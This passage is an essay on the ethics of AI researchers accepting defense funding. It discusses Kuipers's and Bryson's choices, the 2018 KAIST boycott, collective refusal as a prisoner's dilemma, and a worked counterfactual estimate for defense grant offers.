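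Colleagues may treat an acceptance as evidence that defense money is normal in their field. In *The Social Responsibility of Game AI*, Cook (2021) found 28 papers with military funding or military co-authors in five years of two conferences on AI for games, 15 of them from the latest year. He thought the true number was higher because most papers don't state their funding. He argued that such papers help the military recruit students and present a sanitized image of itself. He found that military involvement was growing, but he didn't measure whether it changed anyone's attitude.

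Cook wanted conferences to reject papers with military aims or authors from military organizations, and to require other authors to disclose military links. He also asked researchers to help each other give up defense money, including grants for nonmilitary work. He conceded that this would take time, because people's jobs and visas depend on grants. The disclosure rule would make acceptances more visible, but not refusals.

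The agency notices a refusal only if the researcher has already applied or been invited. Even then, the program manager may not know why she refused. Talking to officials can give them a clearer message than staying away. In *My life as a NATO collaborator*, Borenstein (1989), a pacifist computer scientist, describes telling a military officer that some of the officer's ideas were extremely dangerous. The officer replied that this was a reason for Borenstein to come, since the military wanted to know about any dangers. The officer was evidently willing to listen, though that doesn't mean he would have dropped the ideas.

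Legislators mostly hear totals. In DARPA's count of universities that responded to AI Forge, a professor who seriously doubted the program would have counted as much as an enthusiast. People who never respond aren't counted unless somebody organizes them, as physicists did in the 1980s with their pledge to refuse missile defense money.

The public usually learns about a grant from the university's press office. According to Inside Higher Ed, many universities proudly welcome Pentagon money and don't mention that the research could do harm. In the same article, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University considers it simplistic to see the Defense Department as focused only on war. A researcher who accepts a grant for narrow reasons should explain them herself, because the press release probably won't include them.

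### Kuipers's testimony

Benjamin Kuipers, an American computer scientist, has refused military funding for most of his career. In his doctoral research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he modeled how people form mental maps of their surroundings. DARPA then funded a postdoctoral year in 1977–78. According to the University of Michigan's *Benjamin Kuipers*, he discovered that year that the work mainly interested military agencies that wanted to build intelligent cruise missiles. He decided he didn't want his life's work to contribute to war.

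Kuipers doesn't condemn people who take military money or the agencies that offer it. He told Trinity News that military agencies fund some virtuous research, but he refuses that money too. He calls his refusal a testimony, and says "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful". Because he refuses all military money, a student doesn't have to study each grant to work out what he objects to, as they would if he took money for harmless projects.

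A disadvantage of the blanket rule is that nobody can learn from Kuipers's refusal whether a particular program is dangerous, because he would refuse a good program as readily as a bad one. A researcher who accepts some defense grants and refuses others can warn people about a program by refusing it, provided she explains where she draws the line.

Kuipers mainly wants to show that a computer scientist can succeed without military money, and his career is good evidence that one can. He chaired the computer science department at the University of Texas and supervised 32 doctoral students there, then five more at Michigan. But his career can't show how often such a choice works out, since people who refused the money and had to leave research are much less likely to give lectures about it. Mackenzie, in *A Focus on Trust*, also notes that Kuipers's area of AI offered plenty of other projects.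 Easy access to other funding would make his refusal weaker evidence of strong convictions, but more encouraging to a student considering the same choice.

Kuipers's case for refusing doesn't depend on reducing military research, so the claim that someone else will take the money doesn't count against it. A better objection is that what a refusal tells other people is replaceable too. Students who already know about Kuipers learn less when another professor refuses, unless she works in a field where they thought refusing was impossible.

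### Bryson's reasons for accepting

In 2008, Joanna Bryson, who also works on AI, had the chance to apply for Air Force money to study cultural variation. In *Why I took military funding*, Bryson says she overcame a "gut-level pacifist purism" for two reasons. The call was meant to improve how social scientists use agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals, and she thought this was worth doing whoever paid. She also believed that American planners had caused many Afghan and Iraqi deaths between 2001 and 2004 by misjudging how people from other cultures would behave, and that better research might prevent such mistakes.

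Bryson found the first reason insufficient until she had thought of the second. She supports the first by saying that people who reject such research because of its funder shouldn't use the internet. That argument is weak, since someone can use the results of past military research without helping the military do more. Her second reason is stronger, but it holds only if planners use the research to avoid harm. She doesn't report in her post whether they did.

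A friend urged Bryson not to do work that might affect where a bomb falls. Bryson replied that she might already be doing so, because she published all her code. The friend said she studied the evolution of language because nobody could use it for good or bad. But Bryson built her Air Force proposal on her own research into the evolution of language. Widder and colleagues are much more critical of military funding than Bryson, but they also doubt that basic research is necessarily harmless.

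Bryson had refused other military work. She says she took a job in England largely because she didn't want to do battlefield robotics, which was all that American funders in her part of AI would support in the early 2000s. Anyone who knows both decisions can see that she objects to taking people out of warfare, not to every military project. But someone who only sees the Air Force named in one of her papers can't tell. Kuipers would probably not dispute her judgment of the project, but he would think that accepting the money had made her message less clear.

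### What a respected name adds to a program

Bryson also wrote that if people in the military valued research that helps keep the peace, she was happy to "help those people be successful and look good". Safety researchers could similarly argue that an officer who wants stricter tests may have more influence if a well-known scientist works on his program, and that his superiors may come to see safety as part of good engineering. Other careful researchers might then apply, which would improve the pool of possible replacements.

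The same name can also help officials who care little about safety. They may mention her in a budget request as a sign that the program is responsible, even if she works on a small part of it and has no say over the rest. Cook calls this helping to launder reputations. A researcher could try to find out which is more likely by asking a program manager what previously funded work had changed. A specific answer, such as a test that the military adopted or a system that it delayed, would suggest that the program uses researchers' results as well as their names.

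Institutions could make acceptances easier to interpret. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) want universities to supervise military money as carefully as many already supervise money from industry, with clear rules about which military projects are acceptable. They don't ask universities to give up military money altogether. If a university's rules were strict and public, outsiders would at least know that a project with a defense grant had met them.

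### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018, the South Korean university KAIST opened a research center for defense and AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. According to IFLScience, a post that KAIST later deleted had announced projects including AI-based command systems and an unmanned submarine. CGTN's *AI experts call for boycotting S. Korea university on developing ‘killer robots’* reported that Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, had been trying to find out more since early March.

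On April 4, more than 50 leading AI researchers, including Walsh, announced a boycott of the whole university. In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), they said they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join any project with it. They would end the boycott once Shin promised that the center would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". Kuipers signed the letter, although its demand was much narrower than his own rule. Walsh thought some military uses of AI were legitimate, such as clearing minefields.

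KAIST responded within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University* (Meyer, 2018) reports that Shin said KAIST had no intention of developing "killer robots" and explicitly ruled out the weapons described in the letter. Walsh still had questions, so he consulted the other signers. They ended the boycott on April 9, five days after announcing it, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018).

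The speed suggests that publicity mattered, since Walsh had sought assurances for about a month without getting them. But Shin may have given up very little. If KAIST had never planned such weapons, as it insisted, the promise didn't change its plans. The signers hadn't asked it to close the center or leave Hanwha, and the promise included no outside inspections. "Meaningful human control" can also be interpreted loosely. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that manufacturers now say a human is "in the loop" when someone presses a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing.

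Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one research center (Crowder, 2018). The boycott was certainly hard on KAIST's other researchers, which may be why it worked. About 60 KAIST professors worked on AI, and those with no connection to the center had a reason to want the dispute over quickly.

A defense ministry would have been much harder to pressure. KAIST depended on foreign academics for visits, joint projects and part of its reputation, and the signers could withhold these. Its president could also meet their demand by making a statement. A ministry can buy weapons from companies that don't need academic visitors, and it worries about what rival countries will build. Even Hanwha, the arms company, was harder to pressure than KAIST. According to the open letter, Norway had excluded Hanwha from its $380 billion pension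 fund for making cluster munitions, and Hanwha was still making them in 2018.

Universities won't always have as much freedom as KAIST did. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect many governments to draw universities into work on autonomous weapons over the next decade, and say China already has. Where universities can still choose, researchers might do better to make demands of their employer than of the Pentagon. For instance, a group of professors could ask their university to require every defense project on campus to publish its failed tests.

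### When refusals add up

The KAIST signers acted together, while a researcher with a grant offer usually decides alone. Suppose 12 teams qualify for four awards. If eight refuse, the other four can still fill every award. A ninth refusal leaves one award unfilled, and each refusal after that leaves another.

A team that expects most of the others to accept can correctly conclude that its own refusal won't reduce the number of projects. Yet if all 12 refuse, the agency has nobody to fund. The first eight refusals contribute to that result as much as the last four, because the order is arbitrary. Once everyone has refused, any one of the 12 could fill an award by changing its mind.

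A researcher's refusal leaves an award unfilled only if at least eight of the other 11 teams also refuse. If each of those teams has a 25 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that at least eight refuse is about 0.1 percent. It rises to 11 percent if each team's chance of refusing is 50 percent, and to 71 percent if it is 75 percent.

But researchers who know each other don't decide independently. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that only two of the other teams refuse, and a 20 percent chance that a public campaign persuades nine of them to. On average, fewer than a third of the others refuse. If they decided independently at that rate, her refusal would have about a 0.5 percent chance of leaving an award unfilled, but here the chance is 20 percent. So she needs to know whether a campaign is likely, as well as how many colleagues share her doubts. Her refusal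 might also help start a campaign if other people would see it.

#### Why agreement may not be enough

Even teams that all want the program to fail may find it hard to refuse. Suppose each team values an award at 3 and believes that every funded project does harm worth 1. If all 12 apply and four are funded, each has a one in three chance of winning, so it expects a gain of 1 and harm of 4, or −3 overall. If all 12 refuse, each gets zero. But a team that accepts while the others refuse gets 3 and adds harm of only 1. Each team does better by accepting, whatever the others do.

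Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard example, two prisoners each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would serve less time if neither confessed than if both did. Kuipers told Mackenzie that the model leaves out trust, which lets people cooperate even when they could gain by cheating. People who behave ethically show others that they are worth trusting. On this view, someone who has publicly turned down defense money before is a more reliable partner in a joint refusal.

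A conditional pledge would require less trust. Each team could promise to refuse only if at least nine teams signed. If fewer signed, they could all accept, and no team would have given up a grant for nothing. The teams would need someone to keep the names private until enough had signed. They would also need time, so a pledge that began after the agency had chosen its winners would probably be too late.

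#### If only the careful teams refuse

Defenders of defense funding can reply that coordination may fail and leave the program with only its less careful teams. Suppose six of the 12 teams are careful, the agency chooses among the teams at random, and the careful teams refuse first.

| Teams that refuse | Awards filled | Careful projects | Less careful projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 on average | 2 on average |
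| 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the six careful teams refuse and nobody joins them, the number of less careful projects doubles and every award is still filled. Even with nine refusals, the program has more of these projects than if every team had applied. The boycott reduces their number only when 11 teams refuse, including five of the six less careful teams.

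This reply is strong against a researcher whose main fear is careless work. It is weaker against someone who thinks every project in the program does harm, because awards go empty from the ninth refusal onward, and she sees that as an improvement. In practice, careful teams may be no more likely to refuse than other teams, and the agency may find ways to fill the awards that the example leaves empty.

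The careful teams could make their pledge take effect only at 11 signatures, but they would rarely get that many. They might have more success with a joint demand, as at KAIST. If all six said they would decline unless every team had to publish its failed tests, the program manager could keep them by adding one rule. If she refused, the six would have to decide whether to decline, knowing that the other six teams could take all four awards.

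## A worked estimate for two offers

Suppose a defense agency offers an interpretability researcher $1.5 million for a one-year project that would take 20 percent of her time, much like the first awards in AI Forge. A civilian foundation has also agreed to fund a smaller project of hers. The values below are invented and in arbitrary units, and serve only to show how the calculation behaves.

### A one-year award of $1.5 million

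She begins with these estimates:

- G = 10 for her work on the defense grant, including the work of the students and postdocs it would pay for.
- A = 7 for what she would do with the same time on the civilian grant.
- N = 6 for what the next team would do with the defense grant.
- B = 4 for what that team would do without it.
- p = 0.8 for the chance that the next team gets the money if she refuses.
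- E = 1 for whatever else the agency would buy.

With these values, the formula for the counterfactual difference gives:

D = (10 − 7) − 0.8 × (6 − 4) − 0.2 × 1 = +1.2

So accepting does slightly more good. The usual argument for accepting is based only on G − N, which is 4, so it overstates the benefit more than threefold. Her work on the grant would be worth 4 more than the next team's, but her alternative is also worth 3 more than theirs, which leaves a difference of 1. The other 0.2 comes from the chance that the agency would spend the money on something less useful than the next team's switch to the grant.

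The value of A depends on where the 20 percent comes from. If the grant pays to release her from some teaching, some of her 50 days will come out of teaching instead of research. If that lowered A from 7 to 6, D would rise to 2.2, minus whatever her students lost by having a substitute.

#### Changing one value at a time

The British government's guide to appraising public spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), tells officials to calculate switching values. A switching value is the point at which a change in one assumption would reverse the conclusion. These are the researcher's, with everything else held constant:

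| Quantity | Her estimate | Where D reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| G, her work on the grant | 10 | 8.8 |
| A, her alternative | 7 | 8.2 |
| N, the next team's work on the grant | 6 | 7.5 |
| B, the next team's alternative | 4 | 2.5 |
| p, the chance that the next team gets the money | 0.8 | never |
| E, the other use of the money | 1 | 7 |

She should check A first, because an error of 17 percent would change her decision. If the civilian project is worth 9, D is −0.8 and she should decline. But the civilian grant may also displace another safety researcher. If it has a 50 percent chance of displacing work worth 4 (q = 0.5 and W = 4), it is worth 2 less to the field, and D rises to +3.2 with A at 7. If A is 9 and the chance of displacement is the same, the two changes cancel and D is +1.2 again.

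She should accept whatever the value of p, the number people argue about most, because D stays positive, falling from 2 to 1 as p rises from zero to one. The value of p would matter if the agency had a very good second use for the money. If it would otherwise expand another safety project, with E = 9, accepting would be better only if p were above about 86 percent.

Few funders publish their own estimates of p. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) gives two for a program that provides malaria prevention to children. It put the chance that one of two large malaria funders would step in at 20 percent in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65 percent in Togo. Partly for that reason, it rated the program about 30 times as cost-effective as cash transfers in Sokoto but only about 11 times in Togo. GiveWell also estimated that money freed at the Global Fund, one of the two funders, was about 14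 percent as valuable as the malaria program. Using that estimate, the difference in p alone would reduce 30 to only about 16, so other differences between the two places must matter too.

A reader asked whether GiveWell's probabilities were arbitrary. An employee replied that they were necessarily subjective guesses, but that GiveWell publishes ranges and has occasionally checked what happened to programs it declined to fund. GiveWell's *Center for Global Development* (2024) describes a grant for research into why other funders leave such gaps. GiveWell's researchers work more than 50,000 hours a year, and it still considers this a major uncertainty. A researcher with one offer should therefore try a wide range for p. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.95, her D only falls from 1.5 to 1.05.

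She is probably also too optimistic about G. *The Green Book 2026* tells officials to reduce estimates of a project's benefits according to how far similar forecasts have missed. She could compare her last few proposals with what the projects produced. If she usually delivers 88 percent of what she promises, G falls to 8.8 and D to zero. But if she has overestimated all the other values by the same proportion, D falls only to about 1.06. The main risk is uneven optimism, for example if she has spent a month making the defense proposal sound impressive and an afternoon thinking about the alternative.

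#### If the research does harm

Now suppose she expects the program to do harm, but thinks she would do less of it than the next team. She sets G at −4 and N at −6, keeps A at 7 and B at 4, and assumes that the next team would certainly get the money:

D = (−4 − 7) − (−6 − 4) = −1

If she accepts, the result is her harmful project and the next team's useful alternative, for a total of zero. If she declines, the result is the next team's more harmful project and her more useful alternative, for a total of 1. Accepting prevents 2 units of harm but loses 3 units of other work, because her alternative is better than theirs. The usual argument leaves out this other work and would give +2, since G is higher than N.

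Accepting would instead do more good if the next team were bad enough to bring N below −7, or if her own alternative were worth less than 6. Even then, her moral commitments might give her a reason to refuse, as George's did.

#### Adding influence and signals

The last two terms in the estimate are her influence on the program, (r − s)V, and the value of the signal, S. Either can be negative. The table shows how large their sum must be to reverse each result. The last column shows how large r − s must be for influence alone to do so, if the change is a rule worth 20 that makes every team publish its failed tests.

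| Case | D so far | Influence and signal needed to reverse it | Effect of accepting on the chance of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | +1.2 | Below −1.2 | More than 6 points lower |
| Better alternative (A = 9) | −0.8 | Above +0.8 | More than 4 points higher |
| Might displace a colleague | +3.2 | Below −3.2 | More than 16 points lower |
| Harmful research | −1 | Above +1 | More than 5 points higher |

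*The Green Book 2026* recommends a similar test for benefits that officials can't price. They work out how large the benefit would have to be, then say whether past evidence makes that likely. An increase of 4 or 5 points seems possible if the researcher joins while officials are still revising the program's terms, but too high if her team is one of two dozen joining after the call is out. A fall of 16 points would mean she was far more persuasive as an outside critic than as a member of the program, which few people could claim.

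The signal her acceptance sends could reverse the first estimate more easily. If one doctoral student followed her into defense work and the field lost more than 1.2 units of research as a result, she should decline. If her acceptance also made the rule 3 points more likely, the loss would have to exceed 1.8 units for her to decline.

### A four-hour pilot

The same formula applies to an offer like AICRAFT's, with about four hours of work and a $1,000 stipend, but the relative sizes of the terms are very different. The researcher might set G at 0.5, for what people would learn from two weeks of engineers' work on her idea. Four hours of her normal research might be worth 0.05. The next applicant's idea is nearly as good, so N is 0.4, and he too would give up only four hours, so B is 0.05. With p at 0.9 and E at 0.15, D is +0.12, a tenth of the figure for the one-year award.

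Her time hardly affects this estimate. If the pilot took eight hours instead of four, for her and for the next applicant, D would still be 0.115. The stipend is also negligible, because if $1.5 million buys research worth 10, then $1,000 buys research worth less than 0.01.

But colleagues who see her name on a DARPA project may draw much the same conclusion whether she gave it four hours or 50 days. If 200 people hear about it and two of them each go on to do something she values at −0.06, the signal cancels D, but it would barely change the estimate for the one-year award. She could reduce the effect by publishing her reasons, or by asking AE Studio whether it plans to name participants.

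Her influence on government spending could also outweigh everything else. If the larger spending that AE Studio hoped for were worth 50, and her idea made it half a percentage point more likely than the next applicant's idea would, her influence would add 0.25, about twice D. Someone who thought the same spending would do harm worth 50 would subtract 0.25 and decline.

### Questions to ask before deciding

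A researcher can replace some of these guesses by asking people. She should talk to the program manager before sending a proposal, while they can still speak freely:

- When a team last withdrew from one of your programs, what did you do with the money?
- Have you had to turn down good proposals in earlier programs because you ran out of money?
- Who will use the results, and what will they do if the research fails?
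- Which terms can you still change, and has anyone else asked you to change them?

The first two questions are about earlier programs because DARPA doesn't let program managers say how many proposals a current call received. A past decision is also better evidence than a prediction. For instance, GiveWell based the value it assigned to spare Global Fund money on an analysis of how unused money was reallocated. The question about users matters because, according to GovSignals, AI Forge's sponsors include US Cyber Command, the Army, the Navy and civilian agencies. They could want very different things from the same interpretability method. Anyone else could use it too, since the program expects permissive open-source licenses.

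Her university can tell her about her time and her most likely replacement:

- Is anyone else here preparing an abstract?
- Will you release me from teaching, or will I have to fit the project around it?
- How much of the award will be left for research after overhead?
- If I left halfway through, whom would you propose as my successor?
- May I add my own statement to the press release?

The first of these is urgent for AI Forge. If a university sends several abstracts, the organizers evaluate only the first that meets the requirements. A researcher who submits early could therefore prevent a colleague's better idea from being evaluated without knowing it existed.

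She should ask civilian funders about q and W as well as about her own chances:

- Did you turn away projects last year that you wanted to support?
- If I declined your grant, what would you fund instead?
- Would you pay for the project I proposed to the defense agency?
- Can you decide before I have to answer the agency?

None of these people can tell her much about B, but she could ask colleagues in similar laboratories what they plan to do next year if they don't get defense money. If she still can't find out enough, she could follow 80,000 Hours' suggestion to rely on factors that matter however replaceable she is, such as whether she suits the work and whether it would build skills she could use later. Someone who suits a job unusually well is also probably harder to replace.

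### Common errors

In the first example, assuming that p = 1 only lowers D from 1.2 to 1. In the example of harmful research, the same assumption leaves out most of the case for refusing. If p is only 0.5 and the agency's other use of the money is worth 1, D falls from −1 to −6.5, because her refusal now has an even chance of stopping the harm altogether.

People also assume that the next team would do nothing without the grant. That sets B to zero, which changes the first estimate from +1.2 to −2, so defenders of accepting weaken their own case when they make this assumption. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) deals with a similar problem. In its example, a charity persuades a government to help pay for a pill that saves 1,000 lives, but the government's share of the money would otherwise have saved 250. GiveWell therefore credits the charity with saving 750.

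Like Jacob and Lefgren's American study, other evidence from medicine suggests that losing applicants keep working. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found no significant difference in publications or citations between winning and losing applicants in the United Kingdom, although winners went on to receive much more research income. *Early-career setback and future career impact* found that scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant received an average of $0.29 million less from the NIH than narrow winners over the next five years, but the gap disappeared in the five years after that. The next team may therefore be short of money during the year of an AI Forge award, which is the year that matters for B. It may also publish just as much, but on a subject that does less for safety.

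A researcher can easily count influence twice because her hopes for a program tend to get into her estimate of G. Suppose 1.5 of the 10 units come from her hope that officials will adopt her testing methods for every team. If she then adds 1.5 for influence, D rises from 1.2 to 2.7 without any new benefit. She should count that hope only once, either in G or in the influence term.

Several researchers can also claim the same success. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that counterfactual impact gives misleading results when several parties act. If a rule worth 20 passes only because two researchers both ask for it, each can correctly claim the full 20, since the rule would have failed without her, and their claims add up to 40. Sempere prefers the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined, and here gives each of them 10.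 This shares credit more fairly, but if one researcher already knows that the other will ask, the whole 20 depends on whether she asks too, and she should use that figure in her decision. It would be a mistake for the two to add their figures together when they report what they achieved.

The hardest error to catch is choosing values for the estimate to fit a decision already made. People find the replacement argument attractive when it lets them do something profitable. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman mention that Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 defended British arms sales by saying someone else would supply the weapons. In their experiment, participants could make money from trades that canceled donations for measles vaccines. When any trader could supply the whole market, so that holding back would probably save no donations, 83 percent attempted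 trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. Only 16 percent did so when each could trade one unit, and 32 percent when each could trade three.

Participants considered the trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so the ones who could say "someone else will do it" hadn't persuaded themselves that it was fine. But they may have been right that someone else would make the trade, so the experiment is good evidence that people act on this belief but weaker evidence that they invent it. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, report results consistent with a clear social norm limiting the effect of the excuse. AI safety researchers don't have a settled norm about defense money, so a researcher can't rely on her colleagues' disapproval to stop her from misusing the excuse.

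She can write down her values before she knows how much money is on offer, and ask a colleague who would probably make the opposite choice to write down his. She should also keep the first version. If she lowered A from 9 in March to 8 in April, after the offer arrived, D would rise from −0.8 to +0.2, and she should be able to say what she learned in between.
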